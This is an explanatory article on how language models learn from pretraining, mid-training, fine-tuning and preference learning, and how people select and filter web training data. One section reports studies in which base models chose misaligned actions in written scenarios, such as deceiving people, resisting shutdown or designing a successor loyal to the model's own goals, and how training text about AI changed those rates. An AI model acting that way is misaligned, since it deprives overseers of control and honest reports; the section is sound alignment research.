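# How self-supervised pretraining and human feedback shape what language models learn

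## Background: language models and the stages of their training

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and calculates what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. Developers train the model rather than writing rules for how it picks words. They first have it predict a huge amount of existing text. Later, they have it imitate example answers, and they reward answers that people, other models or automatic checks approve. The first stage needs no labels from anyone, which is why people sometimes call language models self-taught. The later stages depend on many decisions about how an assistant should answer.

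### What a model calculates, and what training changes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The larger models in the K2-Horizon family have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

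To generate text with such a model, a program picks one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and has the model calculate new probabilities for the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favor the likeliest tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and the probability of "that" drops to 0.02. Because tokens are picked at random, the same question can get different answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with particular samples from it, which is a risk whenever someone judges a model by one reply.

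The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each small unit of the network acts on the next. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion parameters but uses only about 24 billion of them for any one token, not counting the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.

Training changes these numbers. At the start they are close to arbitrary, so the correct next token gets a chance of something like one in 250,000. In each training step, the program takes a passage from the corpus, the collection of training text. At each position, the model calculates probabilities for the next token from the passage's real preceding text, regardless of its own earlier predictions. The program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and calculates the loss, which measures how far the model fell short of predicting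 it. It works backwards through the network to find whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have made the right token more probable, and shifts all the weights a little in that direction. If the passage continues with "all", the 0.44 rises slightly and the other three probabilities fall. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

### Four kinds of learning

Machine learning has several names for how a model learns, and people use them loosely. We can distinguish them well enough by where the target or the reward comes from.

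In supervised learning, people supply the correct output for each example. For instance, a person labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the model learns to reproduce the labels. Unsupervised learning has no target outputs, so the algorithm looks for structure in the data itself. Stack Overflow's *How self-supervised learning revolutionized natural language processing and gen AI* gives clustering as an example.

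The target in self-supervised learning is a hidden part of the data. The program hides the next token, the model predicts it, and the token that actually comes next in the text is the correct answer. Nobody has to label the data, because in Jurafsky and Martin's phrase the sequence of words is "its own supervision".

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Nobody needs to have written the ideal output beforehand, but someone or something has to supply the score. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes three sources. In the classical form, the score comes from an environment, such as a game. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned to imitate people's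 preferences. With verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program's tests.

Whether training is supervised or self-supervised depends on the source of the target, so two stages with the same mathematics can be classified differently. When developers train a model on example answers, it still predicts the next token, with the same measure of error as in pretraining. An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) nonetheless classifies this as supervised learning, because each instruction comes with a correct response.

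Text written by a model, or synthetic text, is harder to classify. About 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic. Predicting the next word of a synthetic page is self-supervised by the test, since the answer is in the page. But the people who set up the model that wrote the page had considerable influence over its content. "Self-supervised" therefore describes where the answers come from, not who chose or shaped the text. Hu (2024) makes a broader version of this point in *Large Language Models 101*, a set of university lecture slides, which lists kinds of learning, including unsupervised, and says that all of them "need some forms of supervision, or experience".

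### The usual order of the stages

| Stage | What the model trains on | Where the target or reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, code, scientific papers and other text in bulk | The next token of the text |
| Mid-training | A smaller, more selective mix, often with mathematics, code and dialogues | The next token of the text |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Prompts with example answers | The example answer, from a person or a model |
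| Preference learning | Two or more answers to the same prompt | A judgement of which answer is better, from a person or a model |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | The model's own attempts at a task | An automatic check |

Pretraining is the longest stage and gives the model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. It produces a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that a model with 32 billion parameters took about 47 days to train as a base model and about nine days for everything after that. The nine days include repeated runs in which the team tried different settings.

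Mid-training continues with the same objective on more carefully chosen text. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 and has no generally accepted precise definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) provisionally defines it as a phase between pretraining and post-training, shorter than pretraining and usually longer than fine-tuning, in which more specialised data is mixed with general data. Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, after up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining. The largest K2-Horizon model was mid-trained on about 1.9 trillion, including records of a model carrying out tasks step by step, already in chat format. Ettinger and colleagues also deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in their mid-training mix. Base models of this generation have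 therefore been trained on plenty of assistant-like text before post-training begins.

The stages after that are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Preference learning is easier for the people involved, since a person can often say which of two answers is better without being able to write either. Developers may train a reward model on these comparisons and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, or they may train the language model directly on the comparisons, as the Olmo 3 team did. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually comes last and suits tasks whose results can be checked, especially mathematics and programming.

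This order comes from a recipe that OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The company's staff and contractors wrote demonstrations, ranked outputs, trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning. The whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). Recipes have since grown longer, and Lambert sees the added computing power shifting towards verifiable rewards.

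This order is customary, but developers sometimes change it. For their largest model, the K2-Horizon team started with the mid-trained model and ran reinforcement learning first, separately for five areas such as search and scientific reasoning. They merged the five resulting models by combining their weights, identified what the merged model still did badly, and then used supervised fine-tuning to address those weaknesses. For their smallest model, they replaced supervised fine-tuning with learning from several teacher models. The Olmo 3 team also applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model for research purposes. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) treats the stages as one procedure applied to different data, some fixed beforehand and some generated during training.

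Each stage changes the same set of weights, whatever the order. According to Lin, it is a common misconception that fine-tuning puts a removable filter over a neutral core. A product may well have separate filters too, but they are extra software that training does not produce.

### One prompt, two models

Suppose someone gives a base model the text "Do antibiotics help a cold?" On the web, questions like this often appear in lists, such as on a clinic's help page or in a school quiz. The model may therefore continue with "Do antibiotics help the flu? How long does a cold last? When should I see a doctor?" It may also continue with an answer, or with a forum post by someone with a sore throat. All of these are plausible continuations, and which one appears depends on random sampling.

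The antibiotics example is hypothetical, but documented cases are similar. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce one from early work with GPT-3, in which a prompt to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences produced another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained such behaviour as predicting how the text would continue if it appeared on a random webpage. Lambert gives a later example from a much stronger model, the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush and continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3, which other researchers made by post-training that base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Lambert adds that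 mid-training and better mixtures of data have made base models more flexible, so a current one is probably more likely than GPT-3 was to answer the antibiotics question directly.

A list of further questions does not show that the base model lacks the fact about antibiotics. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) tested something close to this. The researchers took pairs of instructions with good responses and checked whether a model gave the right response a higher probability than a response that belonged to some other instruction:

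p(right response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

Base models passed about as often as models with instruction training. A model can pass even when both answers have tiny probabilities. After the antibiotics question, "No, viruses cause colds" could easily be more probable than "The capital of France is Paris", while a second question, about flu, is more probable than either. The reader would then see only the question about flu.

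For the same reason, *ListQA* (2026), which tests factual knowledge by asking for lists, gives base models a few worked examples before each question. Without them, a base model could score badly either because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't recognize what kind of output the test requires. The examples were enough for base models to pick up the list format. The instruction-trained versions, which were given no examples, still scored substantially higher on the answers in all three comparisons, so format is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

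A finished assistant will typically reply that antibiotics do not help, because they act on bacteria and viruses cause colds, and it may add when to see a doctor. Supervised fine-tuning makes a reply in this form probable, because answers follow questions in its demonstrations. Preference learning then moves the model towards some answers and away from others. Jurafsky and Martin print a similar example, adapted from a public dataset, in which the prompt asks whether garlic, as a natural antibiotic, helps with colds. The preferred answer is that it can help but may make you stink, and the rejected answer is that garlic is perhaps one of the best natural antibiotics and so is likely to help. The label records which answer somebody liked better, not whether garlic works. An automatic check would be little use for a free-form reply about colds, though it could easily score the same question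 in multiple-choice form.

Some of what the user sees does not come from training. Products place a standing instruction, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. Jurafsky and Martin put the length of one Claude model's system prompt at 1,700 words. Many products also let the model search the web or consult stored documents. None of this changes the model's weights, and neither does a correction from the user. If a user corrects the assistant about antibiotics, the correction becomes part of the text from which the model calculates its next reply.

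Suppose an assistant correctly tells a patient that antibiotics won't help a cold. Which stage of training taught it the fact, which taught it to answer questions, and which gave it the confident tone? How much of that training did people supervise, including those who chose the text, wrote the demonstrations and compared the answers? If the patient hears the system called "self-taught", "unsupervised" or "autonomous", will they trust the answer more or less than the system's record of accuracy justifies?

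## How predicting the next token teaches language, facts and skills

The assistant almost certainly learned during pretraining that antibiotics do not help a cold. Pretraining scores a model only on the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. It is not obvious why this would teach a model anything about medicine or how to multiply.

### The loss, worked through one sentence

The loss for a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The loss for a passage is the average over its T predicted tokens:

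loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. The loss on a correct token is 0.74 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.6, 6.64 bits if the model gave it 0.01, and zero if the model predicted it with certainty. An untrained model that gives the correct token a one in 250,000 chance has a loss of about 17.9 bits on that token.

Because the loss is logarithmic, a model reduces it most by raising the probability of correct tokens it had nearly ruled out. Raising the correct token's probability from 0.01 to 0.11 reduces the loss by 3.46 bits, while the same increase from 0.6 to 0.7 reduces it by 0.22 bits.

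Take the sentence "Antibiotics do not kill viruses." Suppose that each word is one token, as is the full stop, and that a half-trained model gives the probabilities below, which are invented for illustration.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | do | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| Antibiotics do | not | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Antibiotics do not | kill | 0.125 | 3.00 |
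| Antibiotics do not kill | viruses | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Antibiotics do not kill viruses | . | 0.25 | 2.00 |

The average is 2.68 bits. The five words supplied five targets without an annotator, because the writer had already chosen each word, and training moves the model towards those choices. If the writer had put "Antibiotics do kill viruses", the target after "do" would have been "kill", and the program would have trained the model on it in the same way. The loss measures how well the model predicts the writer's words, whether or not they are true, which is one reason models make false statements (discussed in a later section).

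Authors also disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of those who write a certain opening continue with one token and 40% with another. A model that gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.97 bits. A model that gives the more common token 0.99 and the other 0.01 has a loss of 6.64 bits whenever the other appears, and its average loss is 2.67 bits. A model therefore minimizes its average loss by matching how often people write each continuation, and a base model that does this well will give some probability to minority opinions and common mistakes.

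The same number also measures compression, because a program can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A model that predicts text well can therefore also compress it well. *Information Capacity* (2025) compares models on this basis and reports that post-training makes them worse at predicting plain text. This would be expected if post-training teaches models to produce good answers, which are a small and unusual part of what people write.

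### What a lower loss rewards

Jurafsky and Martin list sentences whose last word a model might have to predict. Predicting "enormous" after "The room wasn't just big it was" requires some sense that "big" and "enormous" lie on the same scale. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires arithmetic, and another sentence requires knowing who wrote *A Room of One's Own*.

The last example shows how much knowing a fact can improve a prediction. The model can infer from grammar and context that a person's name comes next. If it spread its probability evenly over a thousand first names, its loss on "Virginia" would be about 10 bits. A model that has learned who wrote the book might give "Virginia" a probability of 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.15 bits. Many pages mention authors, birthplaces, dosages and dates, so reductions like this add up to a strong pressure towards storing facts.

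Learning to translate or summarize improves prediction for a similar reason. Web corpora contain some sentences in two languages, and some documents followed by their own summaries. When a French version follows an English sentence, a model that can translate will assign high probability to most of the French.

Steps of reasoning are also text. A worked solution to (7 − 4) × 7 first states that 7 − 4 is 3 and then that 3 × 7 is 21. A model that can multiply small numbers can easily predict the "21" because the "3" is already written, so it only has to do one step at a time. Joining two steps without writing the first one down seems to be much harder, as in giving the birth year of the author of *A Room of One's Own* without first naming her. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), part of a series of controlled studies, tested base models with 8 billion parameters on this kind of two-step reasoning.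 Even the simplest form only began to appear after a trillion tokens of pretraining.

Next-token prediction also teaches unwanted associations. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may learn to connect professors with men, because doing so also lowers the loss.

Learning language, facts and skills would help a model predict the next token, but a large enough network could also lower its loss by memorizing passages word for word. Researchers have therefore had to test separately what models actually learn.

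### When a model can retrieve a fact it has read

A model can predict a page almost perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) showed this using biographies of invented people, because with a real corpus it is hard to tell whether a model extracted an answer from a biography or had already seen the question.

Researchers generated short biographies of 100,000 people, each with six facts: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. They trained small models from scratch on only these biographies. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach them the question format, and tested them with questions about the other half.

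In the basic version, the corpus had one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order. The models memorized it, predicting the first token of a fact from the preceding text more than 99% of the time. After fine-tuning, they correctly answered 9.7% of the questions about the other half. Most of the successes were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model several times larger, trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies, did not solve the problem, and neither did any fine-tuning setting that Allen-Zhu and Li tried.

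They then varied the text but kept the facts the same. Five rewordings of each biography, with the facts in a fixed order, raised accuracy to 41%. Five copies of each biography with the same sentences in shuffled order raised it to 70%. With five versions that differed in both wording and order, the models answered 96.6% of the questions correctly.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts off the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the basic version, until the words immediately before the employer's name, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing. At those words, it was nearly always right. The model had linked the employer to the combination of facts that came before it, roughly as if being born on October 2, 1996 and studying at MIT implied a job at Meta. A question that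 contains only a name does not include those facts. With varied biographies, the classifiers could read nearly all six facts as soon as the name appeared.

Two further results are more encouraging for real models. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even with only one biography per person. When only some people had varied biographies, accuracy also rose for those who had just one. A real corpus describes famous people in many ways, which probably makes facts about obscure people easier to retrieve too.

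These were small models trained on very regular text, so the percentages should not be applied to a commercial assistant, but the mechanism is still informative. Retrieval worked when the training text stated a fact in many different wordings, as thousands of pages do for the fact that antibiotics do not work on colds. Asking about a drug interaction that appears on a single page is riskier, even if the model could recite the page.

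A model is unlikely to lack the space to store a well-known fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), another part of the series, estimates from similar controlled data that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

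### Which documents lie behind an answer

If a model answers sums by recalling sums it has read, the pages containing those sums should influence its answers most. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it from the corpus, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less probable. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues estimated the result instead with a formula from statistics:

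influence of document x on an answer = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here f measures how well the model predicts the answer, and L(x) is the model's loss on the document. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that increases a quantity fastest, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. Roughly, a document scores high if the weight changes that help the model predict the document also help it predict the answer.

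They scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The factual questions were about things like the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple math problems: two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line between two points, and solving linear equations.

The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions given to the smaller model and 30% of the more obscure ones given to the larger model. For reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, although the corpus did contain such answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in less influential documents among the 5 million.

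Text that shows how to do the calculation did rank high for reasoning questions. With the larger model, documents that explain the slope of a line or give code for calculating it appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly lacked this overlap. It also mostly disappeared when Ruis and colleagues tested control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. Some of the overlap did seem to come from the way the steps were formatted.

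Ruis and colleagues sampled only a small part of what the models read, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered for reasoning. They consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so plainly relevant. They also left fine-tuning data out of the calculation, although fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers, and the mathematics was easy. Within those limits, the models seem to have learned a method from many examples of its use rather than storing the results.

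### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

A base model can also pick up a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, or few-shot prompting when the prompt contains worked examples. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example prompt that pairs English words with French ones, including "the sea" with "la mer", and ends with "cheese" and a dash. A good continuation is "fromage", though the prompt never mentions translation.

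Next-token prediction encourages a model to learn to use earlier examples in a text to predict later ones. The corpus is full of glossaries, tables, exercises and price lists, in which the first entries show what the later ones will look like. A model that uses the first three lines of a glossary to predict the fourth has a lower loss than one that predicts each line without using the earlier ones.

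It is less clear how much the model learns from the examples. It already learned French in pretraining, so the examples may only indicate which of its abilities to use. Jurafsky and Martin think examples mainly convey the task and the output format, and cite studies in which examples with wrong answers still improved a model's performance.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models follow a rule or merely copy similar text. Each prompt contained information that determined the right answer, along with a nearby example that pointed to a different one. Of 17 models, about a third favored the copied answer and a few favored neither. The rest favored the answer that followed the rule, and these models were also more accurate. In models saved at different stages of training, the relevant parts of the prompt began to outweigh the conflicting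 example long before accuracy rose above chance.

A more unusual experiment tested models on a task absent from their training text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a base model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers or programming languages. They showed models trained on such text a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

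Levine and colleagues see a hint that the model has learned the idea of an inverse function. The result might also be luck, since a model with 100 attempts can try many one-character edits. All the correct programs were single simple lines or small changes to the examples, and models trained on the modern web did far better. The corpus filter was also slightly imperfect, since the model can give some details of the Second World War. Even so, a model trained on essentially no code could do something useful with a few lines of it, and its success rate rose slowly with the amount of training.

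### Dispositions learned from the corpus

Text also records how people behave and what they think. The loss is lower when a model's predictions match the spread of what people write, so a base model should be fairly good at imitating a population. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared models' answers to survey-style questions with people's answers. Base versions of the Qwen3 models came closer to the human distribution than the post-trained versions did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, although the largest base model spread its answers almost evenly.

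*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes a hypothesis by Marks and colleagues that a model learns many personas during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. If so, the text about AI systems in the pretraining corpus might matter, because the model learns from it how such characters usually act. Much of that text is science fiction about machines that turn on people, or research on how AI might deceive its developers.

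*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training four models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first model got the ordinary corpus. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI using a list of blocked terms, which flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth got the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. These documents showed an AI in a high-stakes situation doing the wrong thing in the third model's corpus and the right thing in the fourth's.

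The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions, which came from articles. The researchers wrote no documents for a second set, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown, before any post-training.

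| Text about AI in the corpus | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% is large, but the fourth model was trained on thousands of documents about each of those scenarios. The drop from 40% to 6% on scenarios those documents did not cover is better evidence that it learned something general. The evidence for harm is weaker, since extra stories about bad AI added six points on the scenarios they covered and nothing on others. Removing ordinary discussion of AI made more difference than adding bad examples, which suggests that a normal corpus already contains many bad examples.

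Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference comparisons. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the ordinary corpus chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The benefit of good examples therefore lasted through post-training, but the harm from bad ones did not, and the model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better than the one with the ordinary corpus. Perhaps bad behaviour that a model can clearly represent is easier to train away, but nobody has established this.

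The timing of the good examples made only a small difference. A model trained on them throughout ended at 13.2% after post-training, and one that got them only in about the last 1% of base training ended at 15.2%. The good examples lowered scores on general tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

These models are small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. Their post-training was also mild by current standards and included no reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. In March 2026, OpenAI's follow-up *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a larger model, about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini, on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, either the good or the bad ones. The model then went through reasoning training but no safety training.

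On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the models still came out in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On most chat tests, including real conversations that tend to provoke deception, models trained on text about good AI and bad AI scored about the same. Both usually did as well as or better than a model trained on neither. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the three were about equal on average. The 340 million tokens may have been too few, or may have come too late. So far, there is good evidence that the corpus shapes how a base model predicts an AI will behave, but much less that this determines what a heavily trained assistant does.

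### Does prediction teach only surface statistics?

The prediction loss depends only on the text, so in one sense it is true by definition that language models learn only which words tend to occur near which. Critics have long argued that any apparent knowledge or reasoning is therefore an illusion produced by counting at a large scale. That claim can be tested if it is about what a model uses to make its predictions, which could be short word sequences or something that carries over to new wording and new numbers.

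Counting short word sequences explains the predictions of small models better than those of large ones. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) cites work by Michaelov and colleagues which found that larger models are more sensitive to meaning and less sensitive to how often short word sequences occur. Counting also does not easily explain the slope calculations, because the same documents helped even when the numbers were different, and the answers themselves had little influence.

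But the objection describes some cases well. The models that had read only one biography per person really had learned sequences of words, which was hard to detect because their predictions were nearly perfect. The third of models that copied the nearest example did something similar. Learning to predict text can evidently teach a model more than surface patterns, but whether it does depends a lot on how varied the text is.

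Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found both kinds of learning in a single behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model solved 42% of the competition-style mathematics problems they gave it. When the researchers made every response begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", the model solved 78%.

The reason was the mid-training data, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and trained the model again. Before the change, responses forced to begin with "Chicken" were correct 2.4% of the time, and in one case the model turned from a factorization problem to a made-up problem about chicken nuggets. After the change, responses with that opening were correct 37.2% of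 the time, about as often as those beginning with "Okay", and the model still used "chicken" normally to mean the bird. When the researchers also put "Okay" before questions in the data, responses starting with "Okay" went on to pose questions of their own, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

They also replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. The instruction "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as telling the model to think step by step.

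The objection is right that an arbitrary association between words triggers the reasoning. But the word "chicken" contains no information about how to factorize anything, and the model still had to solve the problem after it. The effect may be unusually strong in models that have read many synthetic examples with the same opening, and Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For Olmo, though, two tokens were enough to make a model that had seemed poor at mathematics perform fairly well.

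## How people select and shape the unlabelled text

The examples that taught Olmo 3 to reason after "Okay" were synthetic, but most of its training text comes from ordinary web pages. People also decided which of those pages to include and how often to repeat them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers often treat such decisions as trade secrets. The Olmo 3 team published theirs, with document counts for nearly every step. Ai2, the institute that developed Olmo 3, still trains its newest base models in the same three stages (pretraining, mid-training and an extension to longer texts), according to its November 2026 *Introducing Olmicro*.

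### From the web crawl to a clean pool

The web pages come from Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved snapshots of websites since 2007. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 snapshots, from 2013 to the end of 2024. They counted documents at first, and counted tokens only after cleaning the text.

| Step | Web text left afterwards | A decision people made |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from the saved pages | 252.6 billion documents | Which program separates articles from menus |
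| Applying rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.7 billion documents | Where to set each threshold |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion documents | Whether to compare pages across all snapshots |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion documents | How similar two pages may be, and which one stays |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion documents, or 8.14 trillion tokens | How long a repeated passage must be to count |
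| Selecting and repeating by topic and quality | 4.51 trillion tokens, including repeats | What counts as quality, and which tasks matter |

A saved web page contains layout code, menus and advertisements as well as its main text, and the choice of program used to extract that text affects the model trained on it. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a benchmark in which researchers compete to choose the best training data while the training procedure stays fixed. They found that training on text from either of two dedicated extraction programs raised the average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points over training on the plain-text files that Common Crawl supplies.

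The next step is to filter the documents with rules. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, limits on length removed about 40% of all documents, and limits on symbols removed another 22%. Other rules deleted lines with phrases such as "items in cart". A small classifier then estimated each page's language, and the team kept only pages that scored at least 0.65 for English, so this step removes even a good German page about antibiotics.

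People choose each threshold, and a poor choice can remove a whole kind of text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraWeb* that a common rule that filters out garbled pages by requiring mostly alphabetic characters also discards mathematics pages full of formulas. They dropped five customary rules, relaxed three others, and exempted pages that a model had classified as mathematics, science or code. The new rules kept 34.2 billion of the 39.1 billion documents, while the customary rules would have kept 12.7 billion.

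Two-thirds of the documents that passed Olmo 3's rules were exact copies of others. To find near-copies, the team compared the sets of short token sequences, A and B, in two pages:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two pages is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The team aimed to catch pairs with a similarity of about 0.8 and kept the most recent version.

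Removing copies also changes the proportions of what remains. Penedo and colleagues first removed copies across all 96 of their snapshots, starting from the newest, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. Models trained on the result scored little better than models trained with the copies left in. The team then trained one model on the tenth of a 2013 snapshot that had survived and another on the text they had removed from it. The removed text produced the better model, and the surviving text had more advertisements and lists of keywords. A page that people keep online for years probably appears in many snapshots, so cutting it to one copy gives it no more weight than a junk page that appeared once.

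Penedo and colleagues therefore removed copies only within each snapshot. The basic rules left 36 trillion tokens, removing copies reduced that to 20 trillion, and some further rules reduced it to 15 trillion. The Olmo 3 team looked for copies across all snapshots, but planned to later repeat the pages it considered best.

Olmo 3's corpus also includes academic PDFs. Human annotators looked at individual documents to help the team decide which types to exclude for privacy. For example, a conference paper and a bank statement can both contain someone's name and employer, but only the paper is meant to be public. Two language models then applied these criteria to the collection, which removed about 5% of the remaining PDFs.

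### How a small sample sorts billions of pages

Rules can catch broken pages, but they are little help in identifying which well-formed pages are worth learning from. OpenAI's early approach used Reddit votes. Penedo and colleagues describe GPT-2's corpus, WebText, as non-Wikipedia pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes), so Reddit users were choosing GPT-2's training text without knowing it. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier on WebText, Wikipedia and books, and used it to filter Common Crawl, so Reddit votes also influenced the selection of many pages that nobody had voted on.

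Quality classifiers still work this way. Developers collect a sample of good pages and a sample of ordinary ones, train a small model to tell them apart, and run it on the whole pool. A popular program for this, fastText, learns a weight for each word, and often for each pair of neighbouring words. For a page with n of these features, it calculates roughly:

s = b + (1/n) × Σ wᵢ

probability that the page is good = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

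Here wᵢ is the weight of each feature and b is a constant. If b is zero, a page whose weights average 2 gets a probability of 0.88, and a page whose weights average −2 gets 0.12. A page explaining why antibiotics fail against viruses might score well because it contains phrases like "this is because". A page in the same style that wrongly explains why they work would score about as well, since the classifier cannot detect whether an explanation is true.

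The method is popular because it takes little computation. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that a classifier based on a language model takes about 6,000 hours on graphics processors to score 15 trillion tokens, while fastText takes under 1,000 hours on an ordinary server.

A language model also supplied the labels for FineWeb-Edu, a selection from the FineWeb corpus. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the developers trained a scorer on 450,000 of these ratings, according to *EngGPT2* (2026). Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed about 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, about four times as many. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. People chose educational value as the criterion but did not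 rate the pages themselves. Because Llama-3-70B-Instruct is a post-trained assistant, some of the human feedback used to train one model can affect which text is used to pretrain another.

Li, Fang and colleagues compared many filters and got the best results from a fastText classifier. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, on which guessing would score 25%. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens scored between 35% and 44% on it, depending on the filter. A model of the same size trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the selected text reached 64%, close to the 66% of Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computing power to train.

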